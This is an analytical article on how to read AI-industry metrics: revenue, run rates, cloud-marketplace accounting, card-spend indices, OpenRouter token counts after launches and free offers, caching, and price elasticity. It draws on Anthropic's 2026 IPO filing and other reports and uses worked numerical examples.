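| Recognised revenue | Money the company earned by delivering its service in the period | Higher prices, more chatbot subscribers, or a change in how it books sales through partners |
| Run rate | A recent month's or week's revenue multiplied up to a year | One unusually busy month |
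| Paid seats | Licences that customers have bought | An employer buys licences for staff who never use them |
| Active users | People who used the product at least once in a day, week or month | The company counts more products, or puts a button for the assistant in a popular app |
| Tokens processed | Text that the models read and wrote | Longer histories, or automatic summaries above search results |

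Recognised revenue differs from cash received. If a customer pays $120,000 in January for a year's access, the company recognises $10,000 a month. A burst of new annual contracts therefore takes a year to appear fully in revenue, whereas usage-based charges appear at once.

### Anthropic's quarterly revenue

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is preliminary and may still change, and an amendment on 2 November added third-quarter figures. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the third-quarter figures, which are unaudited, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives the earlier ones. Neither article gives figures for the first and fourth quarters of 2025, but these can be calculated by subtracting the known quarters from the half-year and annual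 totals.

| Quarter | Revenue ($ million) | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 376 | – |
| Q2 2025 | 787 | 109% |
| Q3 2025 | 1,382 | 76% |
| Q4 2025 | 2,040 | 48% |
| Q1 2026 | 4,731 | 132% |
| Q2 2026 | 11,555 | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | 16,956 | 47% |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times that of a year earlier, but quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. This may not mean that demand for agents is levelling off, because growth was almost as slow in the last quarter of 2025, and revenue then more than doubled in each of the next two quarters. The new slowdown does look more serious in dollars, since the company added $5.4 billion of quarterly revenue, down from $6.8 billion the quarter before.

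Price cuts explain a little of the slowdown. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the filing's estimate that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Adding that back gives revenue growth of 52%.

The other possible causes have very different implications for agent use. Williams suggests that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products may be close to saturation, which would count against forecasts of rapid growth in agents. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models did poorly for a while compared with OpenAI's, in which case some customers may have moved their agents to a rival. He also mentions claims that usage falls in the summer. A shortage of computing power could also hold revenue down. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as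 $ANT* that the company has at times wanted more capacity than cloud providers would supply.

Anthropic's accounts alone can't explain a slowdown in its growth. If growth in OpenAI's coding revenue sped up in the same quarter, customers switching to OpenAI would be the more likely explanation. If the whole industry slowed, saturation or a seasonal dip would be more likely.

### Who pays Anthropic, and for what

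More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to 30 September. More than 1,900 of them brought in at least $1 million, and about 250 at least $10 million. The 11,900 include "prosumers", or heavy individual users, as well as organisations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). A customer that stopped using Claude in August still counts if it had spent enough by then.

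These counts can rise without any new customers. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which normally means that customers from a year ago now spend nine times as much in total, after allowing for those who left. If the measure compares the same quarter in each year and covers all customers, existing customers spent about $12.4 billion in the third quarter (9 × $1.382 billion), or 73% of all revenue. Most of the growth would then have come from customers Anthropic already had. They may have given agents to more staff, or the same staff may have used agents much more heavily, and it isn't possible to tell which from revenue alone.

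About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue, or $13.1 billion, came from usage-based charges, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). Most of the rest came from subscriptions. In 2025, usage brought in about $3.8 billion and subscriptions $789 million, as 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026) reports, so the subscription share rose slightly, from 17% to about 20%. This split does not separate agents from other uses, because a company that runs a simple customer service chatbot on Claude also pays by usage, and many individual subscribers use Claude Code.

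Pricing gives some indirect evidence on coding. Claude Enterprise users who don't code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. At that price, a company would need more than 11,000 such users to spend $10 million in a year. Some of the 250 largest customers are big enough for that, but most probably spend heavily on coding or on running Claude inside their own products.

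The clearest public figure for a coding product is Claude Code's revenue run rate, which Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* puts above $2.5 billion in February 2026. Anthropic's revenue for that quarter was equivalent to $18.9 billion a year, so Claude Code made up at least 13% of it if its run rate held through March. That share is a minimum for coding as a whole, because other companies also pay Anthropic for API access to run their coding tools on Claude.

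Two of those tools may be among Anthropic's biggest customers. In 2025, two customers that Anthropic didn't name each accounted for 12% of its revenue, or roughly $550 million. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports that some investors guess they are Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Nobody has confirmed this, but if it is right, a very large number of developers appear in Anthropic's records as two customers. Both products also offer other companies' models, so if Cursor's users moved from Claude to GPT, Anthropic's revenue would fall even though the same people were running the same agents.

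### Why a run rate is not a year's revenue

Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). Its actual revenue was $4.6 billion for 2025, about half the year-end run rate, and $19.7 billion for the twelve months to June 2026, well under half the May run rate.

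These numbers are all correct. A run rate of $47 billion means revenue of about $3.9 billion a month, which fits second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion. The mistake is to compare one company's run rate with another's annual revenue, or to mix the two measures in one time series. A forecaster who compared Anthropic's 2025 revenue with its May run rate would calculate tenfold growth, although the run rate had grown about fivefold since December.

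Companies also choose which period's revenue to multiply into an annual figure. Suppose a company earns $100 million in each of eleven months and $150 million in the other, when a large customer has its agents rewrite an old program. Annualising the busy month gives $1.8 billion, but the year's revenue is $1.25 billion. Multiplying the best week by 52 could give an even higher figure.

A run rate is more dependable when customers have signed long contracts. Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn points out, so its run rate could fall quickly. In the amended filing, Anthropic had not yet filled in the space for its run rate on 31 October.

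### Microsoft, Alphabet, OpenAI and Salesforce

The big software companies publish many AI figures, but few of these cover agents alone. The figures below for Microsoft, Codex, Salesforce and Alphabet's tokens date from the first half of 2026, so they are more useful for seeing how the companies define what they count than for judging current levels.

| Company and date | Figure | Does it isolate agents? | What it leaves out |
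|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, January 2026 | 15 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot | No, the product also drafts emails and answers questions | How many of the seats people use |
| Alphabet, February 2026 | Over 10 billion tokens a minute through its API | No | Tokens in Google's own products |
| Alphabet, October 2026 | Over 1 billion monthly users of the Gemini app | No | How many people give it tasks with several steps |
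| OpenAI, September 2026 | 1.2 billion weekly users | No | Which products they use |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | 3 million weekly users of Codex | Mostly | How much work each person hands over |
| Salesforce, February 2026 | $800 million in annual recurring revenue from Agentforce, its agent product | Yes, by product name | How many tasks the agents complete |

Microsoft's figures are easy to misread because the company has switched between measures. In July 2025 it reported 100 million monthly active users for its whole family of Copilot apps, including the free consumer ones. In January 2026 it reported 15 million paid seats for one business product. The difference between the two figures is not a decline, and the seat count doesn't show how many free users started paying.

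The OpenAI total has a similar problem. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gives 1.2 billion weekly users "in all", whereas the 800 million Altman announced in October 2025 was for ChatGPT. The increase of 400 million may therefore include people who use only OpenAI's other products. Alphabet's billion is a monthly count, up from 650 million a year earlier, so it isn't comparable with either OpenAI figure.

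The figure of 3 million Codex users is more informative about agent use than the 1.2 billion, even though Altman gave it in a post, because nearly everyone who uses Codex is using an agent.

Salesforce has combined products in some of its figures. In December 2025 it reported nearly $1.4 billion in annual recurring revenue for Agentforce and its data product together, including about $540 million for Agentforce. Agentforce alone had grown nearly 50% to $800 million by February, but comparing that with December's combined figure would show a fall of more than 40%. Recurring revenue is also a kind of run rate, based on what customers have signed up to pay, and some of them may have bought Agentforce before finding a use for it.

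### A token count that seemed to fall

Alphabet, for example, changed the measure it highlighted. During 2025, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, regularly gave the number of tokens Google processed a month across all its products. This was 480 trillion in May, 980 trillion in July and more than 1,300 trillion in October. On the earnings call in February 2026, he instead highlighted the narrower measure of customers' use through Google's API, which was over 10 billion tokens a minute.

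On a consistent measure, API use grew by about 43% in a quarter, from 7 billion a minute in October to 10 billion. Ten billion a minute is about 432 trillion in a 30-day month, and a forecaster who added that to the earlier series would wrongly conclude that use had fallen by two thirds.

The API figure is probably the better signal of agent use. The wider total includes the AI summaries in Google Search, which many people see without asking for them, so the total can jump when Google shows them for more searches. But the API figure leaves out agents that Google runs in its own apps, and it includes many customers who don't use agents.

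A company may stop reporting a number because it got worse, because it became less relevant, or because a rival looks better on it, though readers often assume the first reason. Ending the old series at its last reported value and starting a new one is safer than guessing how the old one continued.

### Sales through the clouds

Many businesses buy Claude through a cloud provider they already use. The share of Anthropic's revenue from these providers' marketplaces rose from 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (2026), which draws on a confidential draft that Reuters obtained. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) gives 48% for the first half of 2026.

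The two latest figures cover different partners. The 47% covers Amazon and Google, while 星島日報's *Anthropic依賴三大巨頭* (2026) attributes the 48% to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Adding Microsoft could therefore account for some or all of the one-point rise, and the share going through Amazon and Google might have fallen.

Anthropic counts the full price of these sales as revenue and records the cloud provider's cut as a marketing expense, which is called gross reporting. Under net reporting, a company counts only the part it keeps. Reuters calculated that Amazon and Google kept about $351 million of the $2.16 billion that passed through them in 2025, or 16 cents per dollar. Under net reporting, Anthropic's revenue for the year would have been $4.23 billion instead of $4.59 billion, or 8% less.

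OpenAI has told investors and employees that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars, as 龙 also reports. Anthropic answers that accounting rules require the method because Anthropic sets the prices and delivers the service. The two positions are compatible. If 48% of sales go through clouds that keep 16%, gross reporting accounts for about $3.6 billion, or 8%, of a $47 billion run rate. That matters much less for a forecast than whether the run rate will hold.

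The choice between gross and net reporting matters more when the cloud provider keeps most of the money. Suppose two model companies each sell $100 of use through a cloud provider. The first lets the provider keep $16 and reports gross revenue, so it counts $100. The second lets the provider keep $80 and reports revenue net of that share, so it counts $20. The first company appears to be five times as large, although customers spent the same amount on both.

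Choosing gross or net reporting doesn't distort a company's revenue growth if its method and mix of sales stay the same. Anthropic's mix changed, with the share of sales made through cloud providers more than quadrupling between 2023 and 2025. If the providers kept 16% of those sales throughout, net revenue grew slightly more slowly than the published figures, but the difference is tiny compared with the hundredfold rise in revenue.

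### One payment, several revenues

Adding up the revenue of different AI companies would count the same money more than once. Take an invented example, in which a developer pays $100 for a coding agent:

1. The company that makes the agent records revenue of $100.
2. It spends $70 of this on a model, which it buys through a cloud marketplace. The model company reports gross, so it records $70.
3. The cloud provider keeps 16% of the $70 and records $11.20.
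4. The model company rents computers from the same cloud provider to run the model. It pays $30, which the cloud provider also records as revenue.

The agent's maker, the model company and the cloud provider together report $211.20 in revenue, although the only customer that isn't one of them spent $100. If all three doubled their reported revenue, the total would double too, but it would still be more than twice what customers spent.

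The best solution is to count only what final customers pay, here the $100. Another is to subtract what each company pays others in the chain from its revenue, then add up what remains. The agent's maker keeps $30, the cloud provider gets $41.20 and the model company keeps $28.80, which again adds up to $100. Outsiders can rarely do this subtraction for real companies, because few publish what they pay each supplier.

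The overlap is probably large. If Cursor and GitHub Copilot are Anthropic's two biggest customers, nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue was money that those products' makers also counted as their own revenue or paid out of other income. Amazon and Google both resell Anthropic's models and supply its computing power, so they appear twice in the chain.

Total reported revenue can also change when companies switch between buying models and building them, even if customers spend the same amount. If the coding company in the example trained its own model, its customer would still pay $100, but the $70 sale would disappear from the total. If more makers of agents bought models instead of building them, total reported revenue would rise faster than customer spending.

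### Card and invoice data

Payment records avoid some of these problems because they come from the buyer. Ramp, a US company that provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, publishes the best-known series, the Ramp AI Index. Each month, Ramp searches its customers' card payments and invoices for AI products and calculates the share of businesses that paid for at least one. It can also break the share down by AI company, industry and business size.

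In early 2026, a little under half of the businesses in Ramp's index were paying for AI. At about the same time, the Census Bureau's random survey found that fewer than one in five businesses had used AI in the past two weeks. Payment records should give the lower figure, since they miss free tools and subscriptions that staff pay for themselves. The index's much higher figure shows how unusual Ramp's customers are. They include many start-ups and technology companies, which tend to adopt new software early.

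Suppose technology companies make up 40% of a card company's customers but 5% of all businesses, and 80% of technology companies pay for AI, compared with 30% of other businesses. The card company would measure adoption of 50% (0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30%), but the correct figure for all businesses is 32.5% (0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 30%). Weighting by industry would correct this error but, as with surveys, it would not correct for self-selection within each industry.

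Changes over time are more reliable than levels if the mix of customers stays the same. If the card company signed up many restaurants, measured adoption could fall even if all its existing customers kept paying for AI. Following a fixed group of businesses avoids this, but the group ages and leaves out new firms.

Payment data also have gaps specific to AI. A business that buys Claude through Amazon gets a bill from Amazon, and unless the invoice lists each service, the payment looks like ordinary cloud spending. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue goes through marketplaces, so this could hide a lot of use, especially by large companies. Copilot may similarly be one line on a bill for Microsoft's office software.

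The index doesn't isolate agents either. A $20 ChatGPT subscription may cover occasional questions, hours of work by Codex or, since December, a personal agent, and the card record is the same in each case. The adoption rate is the share of businesses that pay, so it also doesn't show how much they pay. Anthropic's existing customers apparently spend nine times as much in total as they did a year before, but even if every business in the index increased its spending on Claude that much, the adoption rate would not change.

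Spending per business is more useful than the adoption rate for tracking heavy use of agents, but it also changes with prices, and a few companies spend far more than the rest. The median shows spending at a typical business, while the total is closer to what an AI company will report as revenue.

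## Correcting for launches and free trials

Payments, downloads and token counts tend to jump when a company releases a new model, and part of the jump usually fades. Curious developers, some of them drawn by news coverage, try the model on a few jobs. The company may offer it free for the first few weeks. Apps that work with several models may make the new one their default, so people start using it without choosing it. Users of the previous version also switch to it.

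Some of these effects change a model's figures without changing the amount of work that agents do. Suppose a coding app that handles 100,000 tasks a day makes a new model its default, and users keep the default for 80% of tasks. The new model immediately gains 80,000 tasks a day, but total agent use stays the same.

### Why Hy4 flash fell by 65%

The Chinese company Tencent launched a low-cost model, Hy4 flash, on 16 November 2026. By early December it ranked third in OpenRouter's table for the past thirty days, with 56.6 trillion tokens. But it processed 8.55 trillion in the latest week, 65% less than the week before.

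A 65% fall to 8.55 trillion implies 24.4 trillion in the last week of November, which leaves 23.6 trillion for the days before that. Use was roughly level until the end of November and then dropped suddenly. Use driven by curiosity would probably have faded more gradually, so the drop looks more like the end of an offer.

One offer did end then. TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy4 flash, cutting AI task costs by 95%* (2026) reports that the model was free until 30 November in WorkBuddy, one of Tencent's own apps, and half price on Tencent's cloud service, TokenHub. But there is no obvious reason for WorkBuddy's traffic to pass through OpenRouter, and it isn't clear that Hy4 flash was ever free or discounted there. OpenRouter's table labels another model "Nemotron 3 Ultra (free)" but had no such label for Hy4 flash. An expired offer is a plausible but unconfirmed cause of the drop.

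Some users may have tried Hy4 flash and then switched to other models. Five newly listed models processed 5.8 trillion tokens that week, about a third of the 15.9 trillion-token drop in Hy4 flash's usage. Other users may have started running Hy4 flash themselves after Tencent published its weights on 18 November (TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026)). A general slump explains little of the drop. Total usage of the other nine models in the top ten fell by 16%, but excluding DeepSeek's leading model, it rose by 6%.

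OpenRouter also handles only a small part of Hy4 flash's traffic. Tencent reported that the model processed more than 50 trillion tokens on its first day, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯混元Hy4系列单日调用量破100万亿，flash上线首日已破50万亿* (2026). On 2 December Tencent announced that its Hy4 models had together passed 100 trillion tokens in a day for the first time, so their total use may have been growing while Hy4 flash's use on OpenRouter was falling.

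凤凰网 also reports that 164,800 people tried Hy4 flash in OpenCode, a coding agent, between 16 and 30 November and used 125 trillion tokens. That averages about 760 million tokens per person, or 36 requests a day if each request used 1.4 million tokens, as in Zhu and colleagues' logs. Few people who are just trying a model use it that much, so a minority of heavy users probably accounted for most of the tokens.

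Launch figures can also understate demand. When Tencent released the larger Hy4 on 4 November, WorkBuddy users hit capacity limits, and Tencent expanded capacity tenfold, according to TechNode's *Tencent expands Hy4 inference capacity tenfold as WorkBuddy demand surges* (2026). Growth after such an expansion may come from people who had wanted to use the model since launch.

### Old versions, new versions and code names

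OpenRouter lists some revised versions of a model as separate entries. Over the thirty days to early December, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 rose 141% to 326 trillion tokens, while the older V4.1 Flash fell 37% to 61.7 trillion. Their combined total grew 66%, from about 233 trillion to 388 trillion.

The 141% increase probably overstates growth even for the new version alone. If "1017" stands for a release on 17 October, the model was available for only 22 days of the previous thirty-day period, so its average daily use rose by 77%.

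By Chu's figures, the older DeepSeek version processed 41 trillion tokens in the week of 5 to 11 October and 13 trillion in the first week of December. The older and newer versions together processed 90.8 trillion in the December week, more than twice the October figure. A forecaster who followed only the older version would wrongly conclude that DeepSeek had lost two thirds of its traffic.

Comparing a new model's use with its predecessor's is also misleading. Tencent said in August that weekly use of its Hy3 model was more than 68 times its predecessor's (TechNode's *Tencent Plans Larger Hy4 Model After Hy3 Usage Jumps 68-Fold* (2026)). Suppose an old model processes 100 billion tokens a week, then falls to 10 billion after its replacement launches and reaches 680 billion. The new model now has 68 times the old one's use, but the company's total has grown only 6.9-fold, from 100 billion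 to 690 billion.

Some models appear on OpenRouter before their makers announce them. In early December, Tinsel Alpha, whose author the table lists only as "stealth", processed 686 billion tokens in its first week. If its maker later releases it under another name, the renamed model will start with existing users, and a forecaster should combine the two entries. Until then, Tinsel Alpha's tokens should count toward the platform's total but not toward any company's.

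### What free access does to the figures

Free offers are common. Willison noted that xAI's Grok 4 Fast was free on OpenRouter for a limited time in September 2025. Tencent has made several. OpenRouter offered a free version of Hy3 preview from 22 April 2026, with the notice "Going away May 8, 2026" (OpenRouter, *Tencent*, 2026). The full Hy3 was free there until 21 July (Willison, *tencent/Hy3*, 2026). Tencent then made Hy4 preview free for two weeks in WorkBuddy and its coding app, CodeBuddy. It is best to record these dates during the offer, because the notice can disappear when the offer ends.

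Aubakirova and colleagues left xAI out of their chart of programming use by company because its models had been free for a time. This removes the distortion from free use, but it also removes xAI's paid use and raises every other company's share. If Anthropic had 48% of programming use and xAI had 20%, leaving xAI out would raise Anthropic's share to 60%. Aubakirova and colleagues describe the measure as requests in the chart's caption but as spending in the text. If the measure is spending, free use already counted as zero and there was less reason to leave xAI out.

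A free offer can also change what people appear to use a model for. For most of the study period, programming often made up more than 80% of xAI's tokens. In late November 2025, when some consumer apps offered an xAI model free, the shares of roleplay and academic work rose. If programmers use 80 billion of a model's 100 billion weekly tokens, and free users then add another 100 billion for other purposes, programming's share falls from 80% to 40%, although programmers still use as many tokens as before.

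### The correction, step by step

The aim is to estimate how much of a jump lasts.

1. Mark the launch, the end of any offer, and any change of default or release of weights.
2. Add up the model family, including old and new versions, free and paid entries, and any code-named version whose maker is known.
3. Fit a trend to weekly use before the launch on a log scale, where steady percentage growth is a straight line. If the company announced the model early, leave out the last week or two, because some users may have been waiting for it.
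4. Extend the line and compare it with actual use 8 to 12 weeks after the launch.
5. Repeat the comparison on a control, a series that the launch didn't affect, and divide the first result by the second.

Eight weeks is usually long enough for a two-week offer to end and for many users to change versions. Waiting much longer makes the old trend less reliable and increases the chance of another launch. Hy3 followed its preview by about eleven weeks, and Hy4 flash followed Hy4 by twelve days. When launches come that close together, treating them as one and counting the eight weeks from the last is safer. For Hy4 flash, the window runs from 11 January to 8 February 2027, so it is too early to judge how much of its use will last.

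Steps 3 and 4 can be combined in one regression:

ln(*y*ₜ) = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *L*ₜ + *e*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the family's tokens in week *t*, with weeks counted from the launch, and *b* is the weekly growth rate on the log scale. *L*ₜ is 0 before the launch and 1 afterwards, so *c* measures the lasting jump. The constant *a* sets the starting level, and *e*ₜ is random variation. The regression leaves out weeks 0 to 7.

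An invented model family has these weekly totals:

| Weeks from launch | Tokens per week (trillions) |
|---|---|
| −6 to −1 | 10.0, 10.6, 10.9, 11.7, 12.0, 12.8 |
| 0 to 3 (new version free) | 30.0, 34.0, 33.0, 31.0 |
| 4 to 7 | 22.3, 22.0, 22.8, 23.6 |
| 8 to 12 | 24.5, 25.9, 26.9, 28.6, 29.8 |

The regression gives *b* = 0.048, or growth of about 5% a week, and *c* = 0.222. Since e^0.222 = 1.25, use in weeks 8 to 12 was 25% above the old trend. At the peak in week 1 it was 2.4 times the trend, so most of the initial jump was temporary. Simply comparing week −1 with week 10 would show growth of 110%, but most of that would have happened if the old trend had continued.

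Suppose the control was also 10% above its own trend in weeks 8 to 12, perhaps because the whole platform had gained customers. The launch then accounts for a lasting rise of about 14% (1.25 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 1.14). A rival model on the same platform is a poor control because it may have lost users to the new one, which would make the launch look more successful than it was.

The 95% confidence interval for the 25% lasting rise is 18% to 32%, even though this series is much smoother than most real ones. The estimate depends heavily on the earlier trend. If the true growth rate on the log scale were 0.01 a week higher, the lasting rise would be only 9%.

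### Do lasting gains show real use?

Aubakirova and colleagues found that open models' gains lasted beyond their release weeks, "implying genuine production use rather than short-term experimentation". Lasting gains are better evidence of production use than a launch spike is, but a series of short experiments can also produce them. Suppose a new open model comes out every four weeks, and each gets 10 trillion tokens a week of trial use for four weeks and none afterwards. Open models' weekly total would stay 10 trillion tokens higher for as long as the releases continued. Aubakirova and colleagues themselves describe "dense release cycles" among Chinese developers.

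People can also use a model regularly without using it for business. More than half of the open models' tokens in the study went to roleplay. Some of that roleplay presumably came from commercial apps, which are also in production, but it is weak evidence that companies were using agents for work. A stronger test would check whether individual accounts kept using the same model after they had to pay for it.

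The study groups users into cohorts by the month they first used a model, then measures how many are active in each later month, including people who return after a break. About 40% of the May 2025 cohort for Claude 4 Sonnet and of the June 2025 cohort for Gemini 2.5 Pro were active in month 5, which Aubakirova and colleagues describe as substantially more than in later cohorts. For GPT-4o mini, only the July 2024 launch cohort stayed in large numbers. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had no cohort that stood out.

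Aubakirova and colleagues call this the "Glass Slipper" effect. Some developers have a job that no earlier model could do well or cheaply enough. When a new model can do it, they build their software around that model and have little reason to switch. People who arrive later are more often just comparing models.

This is plausible, but the earliest users may also be different from the start. A company that moves an existing product to a new model in its first weeks already has steady work for it, whereas someone who arrives months later may only be experimenting. The 40% figure is also hard to compare with later cohorts, because the data end in November 2025. If the first month is month 0, no Gemini cohort after June could have reached month 5, and only one later Claude cohort could have. The evidence from GPT-4o mini is stronger because many of its later cohorts had time to reach month 5.

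Early users don't always stay longer than later ones. Sensor Tower estimates that retention for Muse was higher by December than among its first users. A heavily publicised consumer app probably attracts many people who only want to try it, while the early users of a model on OpenRouter are more likely to have a task for it.

A forecaster should avoid applying the launch cohort's retention rate to everyone. Suppose 100,000 people start using an agent at launch and 40% of them stay for five months. Another 100,000 join later during a free trial, and 15% of them stay as long. In total, 55,000 people stay for five months, but applying the launch rate to both groups would predict 80,000.

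### When the jump is real

A correction can also remove too much. Some forecasters clean a series by discarding unusually high weeks. In the invented example, discarding every week more than 20% above the old trend would remove all the weeks since the launch, including the lasting rise.

The free version of Hy3 preview was due to end on 8 May 2026, but the paid version was still one of OpenRouter's most used models in late May. It would therefore have been a mistake to treat all the model's early use as a free-trial effect. But much of the paid use could come from one large customer, so it is better evidence of lasting demand than of wide adoption.

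A better model may also let agents do jobs they couldn't do before, such as repairing a large program without constant help. Use might then rise slowly, as companies find these jobs and build software for them, and a single step like *c* would not capture the change. Adding the term *d* × *L*ₜ × *t* to the regression lets the growth rate change after the launch. If weekly growth rises from 5% to 7% and stays there, use after a year is about 2.7 times what the old trend would give.

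Five weeks of data is too little to establish that the growth rate has changed, so a forecaster may have to make projections with both the old rate and the faster one until more data arrives. The faster rate is more credible if paid use is rising across many customers and the new tasks differ from the old ones. If the growth comes from one app or a free offer, the old rate is the safer assumption.

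## Correcting for prices, caching and subscriptions

A launch can inflate token counts for a few weeks. Caching and falling prices changed what the counts meant throughout 2026, and subscriptions keep much agent use out of public data.

### Why repeated text is cheap

Because an agent resends its history with every model call, most of each prompt repeats the previous one. When a model processes a prompt, it computes numbers for each token that depend only on that token and the ones before it. The provider can store these numbers and, if the next prompt begins with the same text, load them instead of computing them again. It can reuse them only up to the first difference, so an agent that puts the current time at the top of every prompt gets almost no benefit. Under OpenAI's terms for its GPT-5.6 models, quoted in Willison (2026), the cache lasts at least 30 minutes, writing to it costs 1.25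 times the normal input price, and reading from it costs 90% less than normal.

In September 2026, cached input made up just under 90% of the tokens on OpenRouter's agentic keys, up from about 60% in January. Output was around 1%, and new input was most of the rest. On human keys, new input was still the majority and output was about 12%.

OpenRouter works out the cost of a million agentic tokens at the list prices of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5:

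| Type of token | Number | Price per million | Cost | Cost without caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 870,000 | $0.20 | $0.17 | $1.74 |
| New input | 120,000 | $2 | $0.24 | $0.24 |
| Output | 10,000 | $10 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| **Total** | **1,000,000** | | **$0.51** | **$2.08** |

In the example, caching cuts the bill by three quarters. Cached tokens are 87% of all tokens but only a third of the cost. These figures leave out any charge for writing to the cache. If cache writes were charged at 1.25 times the input price, the total cost would be about $0.57.

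### How much of the growth is new text

If the cached share rose from 60% to 90%, the uncached share fell from 40% to 10%. Uncached tokens therefore grew only about a quarter as fast as the total. If agents' total use grew 20-fold, for example, their uncached tokens grew fivefold. (With the 87% from the price example, it would be 6.5-fold.)

The fivefold figure may understate the growth in new text, because it counts repeated text as new if the cache missed it. In January, providers often failed to cache text that the model had already read. The median provider on OpenRouter cached 44% of agents' input in January and 85% in September. Suppose that only 10% of all tokens were new in both months, and that another 30% in January were repeats that the cache missed. New text would then have grown 20-fold, as fast as the total.

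New text would have grown fivefold if caching had worked equally well in both months and the cached share had risen only because agents ran for longer. Caching improved a lot, so the true growth was probably well above fivefold. Output tokens don't have this problem because models generate each one anew, but models that reason at greater length also produce more of them.

### Splitting growth into tokens and price

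Spending is the number of tokens multiplied by the average price per token. Between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November 2026, OpenRouter's paid tokens rose 44-fold and spending rose 7.6-fold, so the average price fell 83%, to 7.6 ÷ 44 = 0.17 times its January level.

*Chart of the Day* (Kedrosky, 2026) links to an OpenRouter blog post about whether the Jevons paradox is holding, which appears to be OpenRouter's own account of the figures EconoTimes reported. The paradox is named after a nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal, because people would find so many more uses for them.

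The two weeks are 45 weeks apart, and the doubling time is

doubling time = 45 × ln 2 ÷ ln(growth)

Tokens doubled every 8.2 weeks and spending every 15.4 weeks, while the average price per token halved about every 18 weeks. A forecaster who used token growth to predict revenue would expect revenue to double almost twice as often as it did. Token growth doesn't translate directly into demand for chips either, because some models need much more hardware per token than others.

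The average price can fall because companies cut their prices, customers move to cheaper models, or more of the tokens are cached. At Sonnet 5's prices, a million tokens would cost $1.00 with January's cached share of 60%, compared with $0.51 in the example above. If all paid use on OpenRouter followed this pattern, caching halved the average price, and price cuts and moves to cheaper models together reduced the remaining price by about 66%. This split is rough because it applies one model's prices and agents' cached share to all paid use.

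Changes to listed prices may explain less of a fall in the average price than one would expect. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) recorded the prices of 374 paid models every day that month and found that 83% of the models never changed price, with almost as many price rises (123) as cuts (129). Yet EconoTimes reported that the average price fell 39% from October to November. Customers moving to cheaper models probably explain much of this gap. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, an economics paper that uses OpenRouter and Microsoft data, found that open-source models cost 90% less than closed models of similar intelligence, so even a modest shift between them can move the average.

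The count of price changes weights every model equally, but a few models handle most of the tokens, so a price change by DeepSeek could matter more than changes to 300 less-used models. The input price of GLM 5.3 Flash, fourth in OpenRouter's thirty-day ranking, rose from about 2 cents to 15 cents per million tokens during November.

The same equation can be used to check published figures. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, reports that OpenRouter's token volume nearly tripled from March while its revenue per token fell by about 60%, which implies that revenue rose by about 20%. But Asplund also estimates that revenue grew 29% a month for four months, which would make it 2.8 times as large. The periods may differ, but a forecaster shouldn't use both sets of figures in one model.

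### Price elasticity

The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. For large changes, the usual formula is

elasticity = ln(tokens after ÷ tokens before) ÷ ln(price before ÷ price after)

At an elasticity of 1, when the price falls, buyers use just enough extra tokens to keep their spending the same. After a 10% cut, an elasticity of 5.5 means 79% more tokens and 61% more spending, whereas an elasticity of 1.2 means 13% more tokens and 2% more spending.

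OpenRouter put the elasticity at 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth, up to 16 November. The formula above gives 2.2 for the full 45 weeks. Spending stops growing when the elasticity falls to 1, and OpenRouter's latest figure was still slightly above that, although Kedrosky describes the measure as falling ever closer to zero.

Elasticities from different sources may not be comparable because they can be calculated in different ways. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) uses two methods in one example, a 50% cut in the price of bread. It gives an elasticity of 1 if you buy twice as many loaves, using logarithms, and 0.5 if you buy 25% more, dividing one percentage by the other. Using logarithms in the second case would give 0.32.

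Tunguz also gives an elasticity of 4.3 for the businesses in Ramp's data, where tokens grew 11.1-fold and spending 4.7-fold. Those two numbers imply that the average price fell by 58%, but he reports 43%. A 58% fall would make the elasticity 2.8. Ramp may calculate its price series separately from its spending series, which would explain the mismatch but not show which elasticity is right.

None of these figures measures how many extra tokens a price cut causes, because token use was growing anyway. Suppose use grows by 60% every quarter regardless of price. If the price falls by 10% in one quarter and by 40% in the next, the formula gives an elasticity of 4.5 and then 0.9, even though buyers did not respond to price.

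Something like this probably happened on OpenRouter. EconoTimes notes that tokens and spending moved more closely together earlier in the year, so the average price was falling slowly when the measured elasticity was high. The later decline in elasticity may therefore be due more to prices falling faster than to buyers losing interest.

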